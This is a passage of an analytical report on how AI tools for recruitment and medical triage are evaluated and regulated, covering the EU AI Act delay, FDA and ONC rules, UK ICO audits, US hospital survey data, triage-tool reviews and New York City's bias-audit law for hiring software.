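Almost none of these duties is binding yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Parliament endorsed the amended law on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), six days before the old deadline.

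The rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment and emergency triage, will now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms this date and gives 2027 or 2028 as the start for the remaining high-risk rules.

According to Cuatrecasas, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 26 and 27. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so the delay doesn't cover it directly. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is postponed, so vendors presumably have nothing to monitor under Article 72 until December 2027.

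Some rules do apply to employers today. Since February 2025 the Act has banned most AI that infers people's emotions at work, and EU data protection law still covers the personal data of applicants and patients. The 2026 amendments also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help evaluators, who need data on applicants' ethnicity to compare selection rates across ethnic groups. But the change only permits such processing, so an applicant cannot use it to make an employer look for bias.

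### Medical devices after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some health software as a medical device. It clears most such devices once the manufacturer has shown that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that a device may have caused or contributed to. They have no general duty to measure accuracy in use, though the FDA can order further study of particular devices. A triage error would be discovered only if someone connected a patient's decline with an urgency rating made hours earlier.

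The FDA has since shifted its attention towards how a product performs over its whole life. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* traces this shift from an early proposal for a special regulatory route for adaptive algorithms to recommendations for continuous monitoring, transparency and bias reduction.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many AI devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. Much about evaluating devices in real use remained undecided, and the agency asked which metrics people use for safety, effectiveness and reliability, how they define and weight them, and over what period they measure. It also asked what prompts a closer evaluation and how people respond when performance deteriorates.

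Weights and time horizon are two of the seven choices that can favour one party. None of the questions in the FDA's request was specifically about the comparator or about results for different groups of patients, although the background to the request mentions bias and changing patient demographics. Patients appear in the questions mainly as a source of data, through the outcomes they report. Anyone could respond, but only someone already running an evaluation could answer "what metrics do you use?", which probably favoured vendors and hospitals. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said that the request proposed no policy and set no expectations, so it is better evidence of what the agency did not know than of what it wants.

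### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

A second US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), came closer to listing what an evaluation should contain. ONC certifies electronic health record software, and from January 2025 it required vendors of certified software to disclose 31 facts, called "source attributes", about any predictive tool they supplied with it. ONC (2024) explains that the information was meant to help users decide whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe (FAVES).

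National Law Review summarises the definitions of the first three terms. A fair tool's outcomes show no prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group. An appropriate tool produces results suited to the setting and population, and a valid tool has been shown to estimate accurately what it is meant to estimate. In the original rulemaking, an effective tool has demonstrated benefit in real conditions, and a safe tool has an acceptable balance of benefit and risk. All five terms describe outcomes that patients would probably endorse.

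The disclosures were less demanding. A vendor had to state who developed and funded the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, and how well the training data represented different groups. It also had to report validity and fairness on test data from the same source as the training data. The disclosures also covered results on data from other sources, results from the hospital's own patients, and studies of effects on illness, deaths or length of stay. A deployment evaluation needs these most, but the vendor could state that the information was unavailable.

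ONC prescribed no measure of validity or fairness, and no baseline or threshold. Vendors certified their own compliance without any test. The software had to show the attributes only to a limited set of users chosen by the hospital, so patients had no right to see them. But vendors had to publish a summary of how they managed risk. A separate function for sending feedback on individual recommendations was required only for tools based on fixed rules, so a nurse who thought a predictive tool had misjudged a patient had no guaranteed way to record it there.

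Even this requirement is about to end. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, separately, the whole AI "model card" (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule of October 2026, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card. It also ends the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

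ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the wider deregulation as a way to reduce the burden on developers, increase competition and promote innovation. The government expects the whole package to save developers $1.55 billion in compliance and testing costs. Hospitals that still want the information will have to negotiate for it in their contracts.

ONC's best argument for repeal was that hardly anyone used the cards. It said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of the attributes. In a letter opposing the plan, the California Department of Justice (2026) replied that providers had told its investigators they needed such information. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150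 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey is weak evidence of use, since respondents could easily rate transparency as important without ever reading a model card.

The letter's more telling evidence is that when the state's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022, many said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also had little insight into how vendors built their models. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds that most public comments opposed removing the cards, and that some said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. If so, counting how many nurses opened a card was a poor test of its value. ONC could have asked whether any hospital had refused or changed a tool because of a card.

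### The UK's audits of recruitment software

An inspection can reveal whether companies do what a rule requires. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited "several" companies that make or supply AI tools for recruitment, but it gives no exact number. The audits were consensual, so the companies with the most to hide could have declined.

The auditors checked compliance with data protection law, which gives applicants some protection against unfair or excessive use of their data. They excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes. The findings therefore don't cover the LLM-based screening tools that employers can now buy.

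Many of the vendors monitored accuracy and bias and corrected problems they found, according to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*, but some did not test for accuracy. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names, which BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) gives as an example of unfair processing. A vendor might make such guesses to check for bias, but if the guesses are often wrong, the bias check will be wrong too, and asking applicants directly would be fairer and more accurate.

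The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. Among other things, it told companies to collect less personal data and to explain clearly to candidates how the AI would use it. The companies accepted every recommendation at least partially, but this doesn't show how many they carried out. The ICO also published questions for employers to ask vendors before buying a tool. Its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics made automated decisions in recruitment a priority.

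These audits gave more weight to applicants' interests than a check on time to hire would have. But a vendor could still comply with data protection law with a tool that is poor at recognising good candidates, as long as the vendor had tested the tool, handled the data fairly and been open about its use.

### Outcomes, metrics and redress

The table compares the rules by whether they name an outcome, who chooses the metric, and what an affected person can see or contest.

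| Rule or inspection | Outcome or procedure | Who chooses the metric | What an affected person can see or contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU vendor monitoring, from December 2027 | Procedure, apart from serious incidents | Vendor | May complain to the authority, but has no right to the monitoring results |
| EU operator monitoring, from December 2027 | Procedure | Largely the vendor, through its instructions | Learns that AI was used, and may ask for an explanation of a harmful decision |
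| EU rights assessment, from December 2027 | Procedure | Operator | A published summary, if the operator is a public authority |
| FDA reporting after clearance | Outcome: death, injury or malfunction | The law defines what to report, with no general accuracy metric | May report a problem and search a public database of reports |
| ONC disclosures, until 28 December 2026 | Procedure | Vendor | A public summary of risk management |
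| ICO audits | Procedure | ICO chose the legal tests, vendors their own accuracy measures | A published overview of the findings |

A right to contest a decision is useful but much narrower than a right to contest an evaluation. An applicant who obtains an explanation may get her own rejection reversed. But to show that a tool regularly overlooks people like her, she would need results for many applicants, and none of these rules gives her a right to them.

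Inspection records can supply that kind of evidence, although it may take a lawsuit to get them. Nonalgorithmic describes records about a pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, will approve a treatment in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained the records by suing. In the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and did not disclose this publicly.

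In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. So clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI had not necessarily made errors, since a cautious system might refer any doubtful request to a person. But patients and doctors can see from these figures how much depends on human review, which they could not have learned from a certificate of compliance.

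### Who should choose the metric

There are good reasons to leave metrics to the operator. ONC's rule covered tools that predict sepsis, models that draft clinical notes and software that routes messages, and no single measure would suit all of them. ONC preferred to let industry, academics and professional bodies work out which information fits each use. A hospital also knows how many beds it has and how quickly its staff can respond, so it can choose an alert threshold better than a legislator can. The technology also changes quickly. The AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties for hiring tools will start in late 2027, and by then a metric written for a CV-scoring model might suit few of the tools on sale.

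An operator can know its own context well and still overlook someone else's criterion for success. The California letter describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots. Clinics double-booked patients with few resources and from marginalised groups more often. The tool might have predicted missed appointments accurately, and a clinic that wanted full schedules could have counted it a success, but the patients who turned up and had to share a slot would have disagreed.

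If operators choose how to measure success, they may leave that choice to the vendor, who knows less about the setting and has a product to sell. The hospitals in California described this, and the AI Act would write a similar dependence into law by tying the operator's monitoring to the vendor's instructions. Buyers will also struggle to compare tools if each vendor chooses its own metric.

Local knowledge is a much stronger reason to let hospitals set thresholds than to let them decide what an evaluation reports. A regulator could require every triage evaluation to report missed critically ill patients and false alarms, for each main patient group and on the hospital's own data, while leaving the threshold to the hospital. New York City's law already specifies a metric for hiring tools but no pass mark, and ONC's form had spaces for local results that vendors were free to mark as unavailable.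 Filling in those spaces would cost money, and hospitals would have to follow up patients whom the tool had rated as less urgent. But without that follow-up, neither the hospital nor the vendor can know how many critically ill patients the tool missed.

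## Surveys and reviews of what evaluators measure

The rules mostly let vendors and operators choose their own metrics, so their choices matter. The American Hospital Association (AHA) collects data on hospitals' choices in its yearly information technology survey. It invites the chief executive of every hospital to take part and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, complete the survey. ONC, the agency behind the model cards, funds it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed two years of responses for the agency in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*.

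### What hospitals report testing

In 2024, the survey drew replies from 2,253 nonfederal hospitals, a response rate of 51%. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership, location and other characteristics between hospitals that replied and those that didn't. But if hospitals that test their AI were also more likely to respond, the results still overstate how common testing is.

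An estimated 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records. The term covers any statistical model that sorts people or gives them a risk score, such as a sepsis warning or a prediction of who will miss an appointment. Hospitals with such models reported how many of those models had been evaluated on their own data or their parent health system's.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After implementation |
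|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated at least one model, 2024 | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Evaluated all or most models, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Did not know, 2024 | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| Evaluated at least one model, 2023 | 80% | 73% | Not asked |
| Evaluated all or most models, 2023 | 63% | 44% | Not asked |

In the 2024 figures, only about 3% of hospitals reported testing no model for accuracy, and about 5% reported testing none for bias. Hospitals that didn't answer "yes" usually answered "don't know". A fifth of respondents gave that answer for bias, even though the AHA had asked for the best-informed person at the hospital to respond.

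### Why one survey yields both 44% and 74%

Earlier in 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues had published much less encouraging figures in *Health Affairs*, using the 2023 round of the same AHA survey. They found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*.

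Nearly all of the gap between the two headline figures for bias testing, 44% and then 74% a year later, comes from the counting rule. Chang and colleagues' headline figure includes every hospital that had evaluated at least one model, and on that count the share testing for bias barely moved, from 73% to 74%. Nong's 44% matches the share that had tested all or most of their models in 2023, and her 61% for accuracy is close to the 63% on the same count. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a later paper by Nong and two of Chang's co-authors, explicitly counts a hospital only if it evaluated most or all of its models, and the *Health Affairs* paper very probably did the same. The remaining two-point difference for accuracy may come from how each team handled missing answers.

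The share of hospitals meeting the stricter rule rose from 44% to 57% for bias and from 63% to 71% for accuracy. A hospital that runs twenty models and has checked only one of them for bias still counts towards the 74%. The stricter rule is more useful to a patient, who can't know which of a hospital's models will score her.

The stricter figure leaves out another 29% of hospitals that, by Chang and colleagues' count, had tested some or a few of their models for bias that year, so it is also easy to misread. McDill's article states that fewer than half of the hospitals evaluated their tools for potential bias, which suggests that the rest did nothing.

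Both analyses found large differences between hospitals. In 2024, 62% of hospitals belonging to a larger system had tested all or most of their models for bias, compared with 31% of independent hospitals. Nong worries that rural and poorly funded hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that were designed for quite different patients, and then can't afford to check them. That worry seems right, but the wording of the question probably widens the gap. A hospital may count tests on data from anywhere in its health system, so a small rural hospital can answer "yes" because of a test at a big city hospital under the same owner. This is a weaker standard than what the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) calls local evaluation, which is checking how a model performs in the hospital that uses it.

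### What a "yes" is worth

The AHA doesn't ask hospitals in its survey what score would have led them to reject a model, or whether they have ever changed a threshold or switched off a tool after a bad result. The survey can therefore show at most that hospitals ran tests, not that anyone had to act on the results.

Even that evidence is weak, because the form doesn't record which metric a hospital used. Its examples of accuracy measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the model leaves unflagged. Sensitivity matters most to a patient whose illness might be missed, while specificity matters to a manager short of beds. A hospital that calculated either could tick the box. The form's example of a bias test is whether false positives are equally common across groups of patients. With a sepsis warning,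 a patient from a badly served group would probably care more about whether the model misses people like her, and a model could pass the false-positive test while missing more cases in her group than in others.

Hospitals also do not say which models they tested. In 2024, 61% of hospitals with predictive AI used it for billing and 67% for scheduling. The list of uses does not include emergency triage. A clinic algorithm in San Francisco predicted missed appointments and led to double-booking of marginalised patients. Checking its predictions would have counted as an accuracy test.

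According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, Nong's paper starts from the same FAVES standard as ONC's model cards. But the 2023 form covered only accuracy and bias, which correspond roughly to "valid" and "fair". In 2024 the AHA added evaluation after implementation, which could cover effects on patients or only a monthly check that the software still runs.

The figures also leave out the fastest-growing kind of AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025, most often to write up notes from recorded consultations. The AHA asked that year whether hospitals had evaluated these tools, but the paper reports only adoption. The AHA's form gives "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy for generative AI. A doctor might find a draft note useful because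 it saves ten minutes, while the patient might care more that it doesn't list a drug she has never taken.

### Who is accountable inside the hospital

In 2024 the AHA also asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating models and let them pick several answers. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive models, 60% named department heads, 56% another committee such as one for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. 3% chose "none of the above". About three-quarters named more than one, and 13% named all five.

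Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a bank's models. All three work for the bank, and everyone on the AHA's list similarly works for the hospital or sits on one of its committees. The chief information officer, who typically fills in the form, is also one of the form's examples of an accountable senior executive. So in many hospitals, the person reporting that the evaluations took place may be one of the people responsible for them.

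The list of five options leaves out patients and has no space to write in another answer. It also leaves out nurses and others who use the tools, unless they head a department or belong to a committee. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has the same five options, as does the American Hospital Association (2026) form. A committee may well have a patient member, so the list doesn't prove that hospitals exclude patients. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* notes that developers and scholars recommend involving patients in evaluation, but no one can tell from the survey whether any hospital does.

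The 2025 form included one question about end users, on the number of AI tools for which they could see information on development and testing. The AHA dropped that question in 2026. The new form has ten items on "patient engagement", but they concern activities such as viewing records online and exchanging messages with staff.

For hiring, the ICO's audits are a poor substitute for a survey of this kind because they covered vendors rather than employers and their findings on testing can't be turned into percentages.

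### What "safe" means in studies of triage tools

Aymn Alamoudi and colleagues' October 2026 review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, covers studies that followed real patients using a triage tool and excludes tests on invented cases or old records. The database search produced 2,209 records, and only four studies qualified. All four tools run on fixed rules or decision trees rather than machine learning or generative AI, so the results may not apply to the newer tools patients now use.

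The four studies are by Liu and colleagues in Finland, Chan and colleagues in Canada, Verzantvoort and colleagues in the Netherlands, and Judson and colleagues in the United States. In each, patients entered their own symptoms, so they were end users.

| Study | Reference standard | What counted as safe or correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 877 patients | A nurse's triage | The same urgency, a higher one, or a lower one that did not turn an urgent case into a non-urgent one | 97.6% |
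| Canada, 300 primary care patients | A physician's triage | The same urgency only | 85% |
| Netherlands, 126 app users | A nurse's advice by telephone | The same advice on whether to call a doctor | 81% |
| United States, 1,129 sessions | A visit to an emergency department within 48 hours | Emergency advice for patients who then went | 14 of 16 visits |

The Finnish tool's 97.6% safety rate depends on which ratings count as unsafe, so it doesn't show that the tool is the safest. The tool gave 471 patients the same urgency as the nurse did, 255 a higher one and 151 a lower one. Liu and colleagues counted only 21 of those 151 as unsafe. If all 151 counted as unsafe, the rate would be 82.8%. Under the Canadian rule, which requires an exact match, it would be 53.7%, the lowest of the three tools with a safety rate.

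The lenient rule is defensible because a tool that sends someone to a doctor unnecessarily has not endangered that person. Liu and colleagues reviewed each of the 21 critical cases and found no harm to patient safety. But counting over-triage as acceptable suits a cautious patient better than a crowded clinic. In the Dutch study, 60% of the people whom the app over-triaged intended to follow its advice, which would probably have led to many unnecessary appointments.

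The reference standards differ as much as the definitions. When a nurse's judgement is the standard, the tool cannot score higher than the nurse. If both miss a heart attack, the tool scores as safe, and if it catches one that the nurse missed, it scores as over-cautious. A physician's judgement has the same drawback, although physicians and nurses may not make the same mistakes. Both standards measure whether the tool matches staff judgement closely enough to replace a member of staff, which is closer to the clinic's criterion than to the patient's.

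Judson and colleagues avoided this by looking at what patients did next, but what patients do depends on more than how ill they are. Of the people the tool told to seek emergency care, 53% did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some presumably didn't need emergency care. Others may have been afraid of the bill, or of catching Covid-19, the illness the tool was for. The tool also influences its own score, since people who are told to go to hospital are more likely to go. Someone who followed bad advice to stay at home and collapsed on the third day would have counted as a success.

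Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the Finnish, Canadian and Dutch results and got a safe-triage rate of 90.8%, but the confidence interval, 31.9% to 99.5%, is too wide for that rate to be useful. They also recalculated the error rates using the same dividing line between professional care and self-care, which narrowed the interval for under-triage from 0–92% to 0.8–32.6%. Incompatible definitions therefore explain part of the disagreement, and researchers could remove that part by agreeing on one definition.

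None of the four studies assessed adverse events. The review also states that no study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. A vendor could quote that statement accurately in a brochure, but it is very weak evidence of safety because no study followed patients long enough to detect such events.

None of the four studies analysed accuracy by social group, although the Canadian and American researchers already had enough data to do so. Verzantvoort and colleagues compared users' satisfaction and willingness to follow the advice by age and sex, but not whether the advice was right. Liu and colleagues collected no demographic data, and none of the four studies recorded disability. Alamoudi and colleagues list the lack of patient involvement in their review as a limitation, and acknowledge that patients could have helped decide which outcomes and groups mattered most.

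### Emergency departments

Research on emergency triage has a better reference standard. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review by Ashour and colleagues that also appeared in October 2026, includes 27 studies and pools four of them, which scored models on whether adult patients later needed critical care or deteriorated. These outcomes are much closer to what a patient fears than disagreement with a nurse is, and scoring against them allows a model to do better than the nurse.

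The models ranked patients by risk better than conventional triage did. Their pooled AUC, which measures this ranking ability, was 0.874, while conventional triage scored between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same four studies. But AUC does not determine where a hospital should set the threshold, and patients and managers are most likely to disagree about that. Ashour and colleagues also warn that a good AUC does not establish better outcomes for patients.

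The review also projects what such models might do at particular thresholds. Per 10,000 visits, it estimates 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. The least favourable ends of those ranges give ten extra false alarms for each miss avoided, which anyone who considers a miss more than ten times as bad as a false alarm should accept. However, these estimates depend on assumptions about thresholds and, in some cases, about how many patients are critically ill. The review's findings on cost and equity are also projections, so they can't show that any hospital saved money or treated groups of patients more equally.

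Unlike Alamoudi and colleagues, Ashour's team accepted studies that used past patients' records, which is probably one reason they found machine-learning models to review and Alamoudi's team didn't. A high score on old records shows that a model could have ranked those patients well, but not what nurses would have done with its advice. Before-and-after studies, such as those of the tool Levin and colleagues evaluated, are better suited to that question.

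Nurses' views are largely missing from this literature. In *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) looked for data on user acceptance in six studies. Four reported none. For the fifth, the reviewers inferred acceptance from the participation of 19 nurses, although nurses may join a trial at their own hospital because a manager asked them to. For the sixth, they recorded acceptance as potentially high because the designers aimed to make the system user-friendly. The studies did measure how long triage took, how complete the records were and how well the systems predicted urgency or admission.

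The review's abstract may also overstate how much machine learning helps. It reports that machine learning cut mis-triage by 0.3 to 8.9%. The lower figure is a real reduction, from 1.2% to 0.9% in a Chinese hospital. But the only 8.9% in the review's account of individual studies is an error rate, the share of patients whom a symptom app in Germany under-triaged.

### What model developers leave to outsiders

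Many newer tools for hiring, health and moderation run on general-purpose models from a few large developers, so operators also depend on what those developers chose to test. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, and the rest contained at least some results from developers on their own models. The researchers looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic it did not mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

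Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64 on a score that measures how much detail an evaluation gives, not how good it is. The comparison probably favors third parties, because Reuel and colleagues found their papers by searching for each topic. A paper on bias was bound to contain something about bias, whereas a developer's report could score 0 on every topic it left out. Even allowing for this, the developers' average is low, and some developers used to give more detail. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models, but only vaguely for its most recent one in the sample.

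Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. For example, anyone with access to a model can test whether it rates CVs differently when the applicant's name changes. But only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for how much, and just 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned such work.

In interviews, ten people from organisations that develop models explained why they leave things out. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias gets reasonable attention but is not a priority, and that the company plays it down because of the political climate. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention, partly because companies fear for their reputations. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are,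 and the study deliberately looks at models apart from any particular use. But an employer who wants to know whether a model will treat older applicants fairly is unlikely to find the answer in the developer's report, and will have to test the model on its own applicants or find someone who can.

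## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

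The employer has this duty even when a vendor built the tool. *Auditing Work* explains that the city could not easily have regulated vendors because few are based in New York.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score, ranking or recommendation alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion or another test's result. The computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. A scoring formula whose weights a manager set by hand is therefore exempt, even if the manager chose them to discriminate.

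Under the rule, people are candidates for employment only once they have applied for a specific job. A tool that searches a CV database for people to contact, like the one at Jobindex, would presumably be exempt, even though it influences who applies.

Whether a tool needs an audit depends on how the employer uses it, and the employer decides whether its use qualifies. Suppose two firms buy the same CV-scoring model. One interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other says its recruiters give the score the same weight as work experience and the cover letter, so it doesn't need one. An applicant to the second firm has no formal way to dispute that decision.

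### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects applicants for the next stage, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number selected by the number who applied. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor compares men with women, then racial and ethnic groups, and then combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The table shows part of an example from the city's rule, in which an employer uses a tool to screen CVs.

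| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". Only one ratio in the city's full example is below 0.8. It is based on a group of 17 women, and would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. An auditor could leave this ratio out, because the city's rule allows auditors to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

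Other tools score applicants without selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, and compares the groups in the same way. In the rule's second example, a tool that scores "culture fit", 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The groups contain only 16 men and 12 women, but the rule gives the figure without comment, since no ratio, however low, breaks this law.

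The median is convenient because an auditor can calculate it without knowing the employer's cutoff. But few employers can interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. An audit that follows the city's formula would give a ratio of 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men. In that case, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the women's ratio is 0.33.

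### What employers publish, and what follows a bad result

The employer must post the audit's date and a summary of its results in the jobs section of its website. The summary must explain where the data came from and give the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer doesn't have to send any of this to the city, which keeps no public register of audits.

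Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, though a notice on the website is enough. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

An employer that breaks these rules faces penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. On the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, people can report an employer that did not get an audit, post a summary or give notice, but the list does not include using a tool that did badly in its audit. The department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023). Other discrimination laws still apply, so a low ratio may have consequences, but a different authority or a court would impose them.

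### What the audit does not measure

An employer that picked applicants at random would do very well in one of these audits, even though it would be hiring no better than chance. Every large group would have a similar selection rate, so the ratios would be close to 1.

The audit doesn't test whether people with high scores do the job well. Under federal practice, an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 may have to justify its selection method, for instance by showing that the qualities it tests for matter in the job. New York adopted the ratio but doesn't require this justification. Its audit measures whether selection rates are equal, which is closest to what an equality regulator wants. It doesn't measure the employer's main criterion, which is good recruits, or the applicant's, which is fair consideration of their qualifications.

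A low ratio is also hard to interpret by itself. The tool may undervalue a group, or the applicants from that group may have been less qualified for that job. The published tables don't distinguish between these explanations.

The required audits do not cover age or disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission after being accused of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under Local Law 144 would have compared men and women of all ages, so it could easily have missed this. Age is also at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over widely used hiring software.

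The argument that disability would be too hard to measure has some merit. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the city that disability, sexual orientation and religion are hard to estimate from limited information, and that people may not want to disclose them. The argument is much weaker for age, which applicants could give on the same voluntary form as their sex and race.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law also doesn't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. The rule's example of a selection rate counts women selected for interview "after use of" a tool. That number could combine the software's choices with a recruiter's, so a biased recruiter could make a fair tool look biased, or a fair recruiter could mask a tool's bias.

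### Who shaped the definitions

The department rewrote its rule twice after public consultation. The last round, in January 2023, drew 46 comments. In *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and her colleagues counted 13 from civil society organisations, seven from developers of hiring systems, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from employment platforms. Labour unions were poorly represented, and only a few comments discussed in detail how the rule would affect applicants.

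*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) shows how far apart business and worker representatives were. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted the law to cover only tools on which an employer relies "solely". It argued that AI helps employers avoid their own unconscious bias and consider more applicants during a labour shortage. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, warned that the exceptions would defeat the law, because any employer could describe its tool as one factor among many. It asked the department to drop the test of whether the tool outweighs every other criterion, and to extend the rule to tools that modify a human conclusion as well as those that overrule one.

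Neither side got the scope it wanted. The final rule kept all three tests, so it covers more than sole reliance, but it also kept the "weighted more than any other" wording and did not restore "modify". The compromise helped employers more. *Auditing Work* notes that no tool on the market appears to replace human judgement in hiring completely, so whether the rule covers a tool depends almost entirely on what counts as substantial assistance, and employers decide that for themselves.

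The Chamber also lost the argument over who may conduct the audits. It wanted to allow anyone who had not helped use or develop the tool, and objected that there were no universal standards or certificates for outside auditors. The department instead excluded anyone who worked for the employer or vendor, or had a financial interest in either. The Chamber was right that standards were missing, but in-house auditors would have lacked them too.

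In a third dispute, the Institute for Workplace Equality, an association of employers, asked whether an auditor could use simulated data when no real data existed. The final rule permits "test data" if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. It defines test data only as data that do not come from actual use of the tool, and requires the summary to explain how they were produced.

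### What auditors found when they started work

Groves and her colleagues also interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the system well. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some prepared companies for an audit, some advised on how to fix problems, and others certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Two felt being paid by the company they audited could compromise their independence. Others wanted to work more closely with clients, because the clients' data was otherwise too poor to audit.

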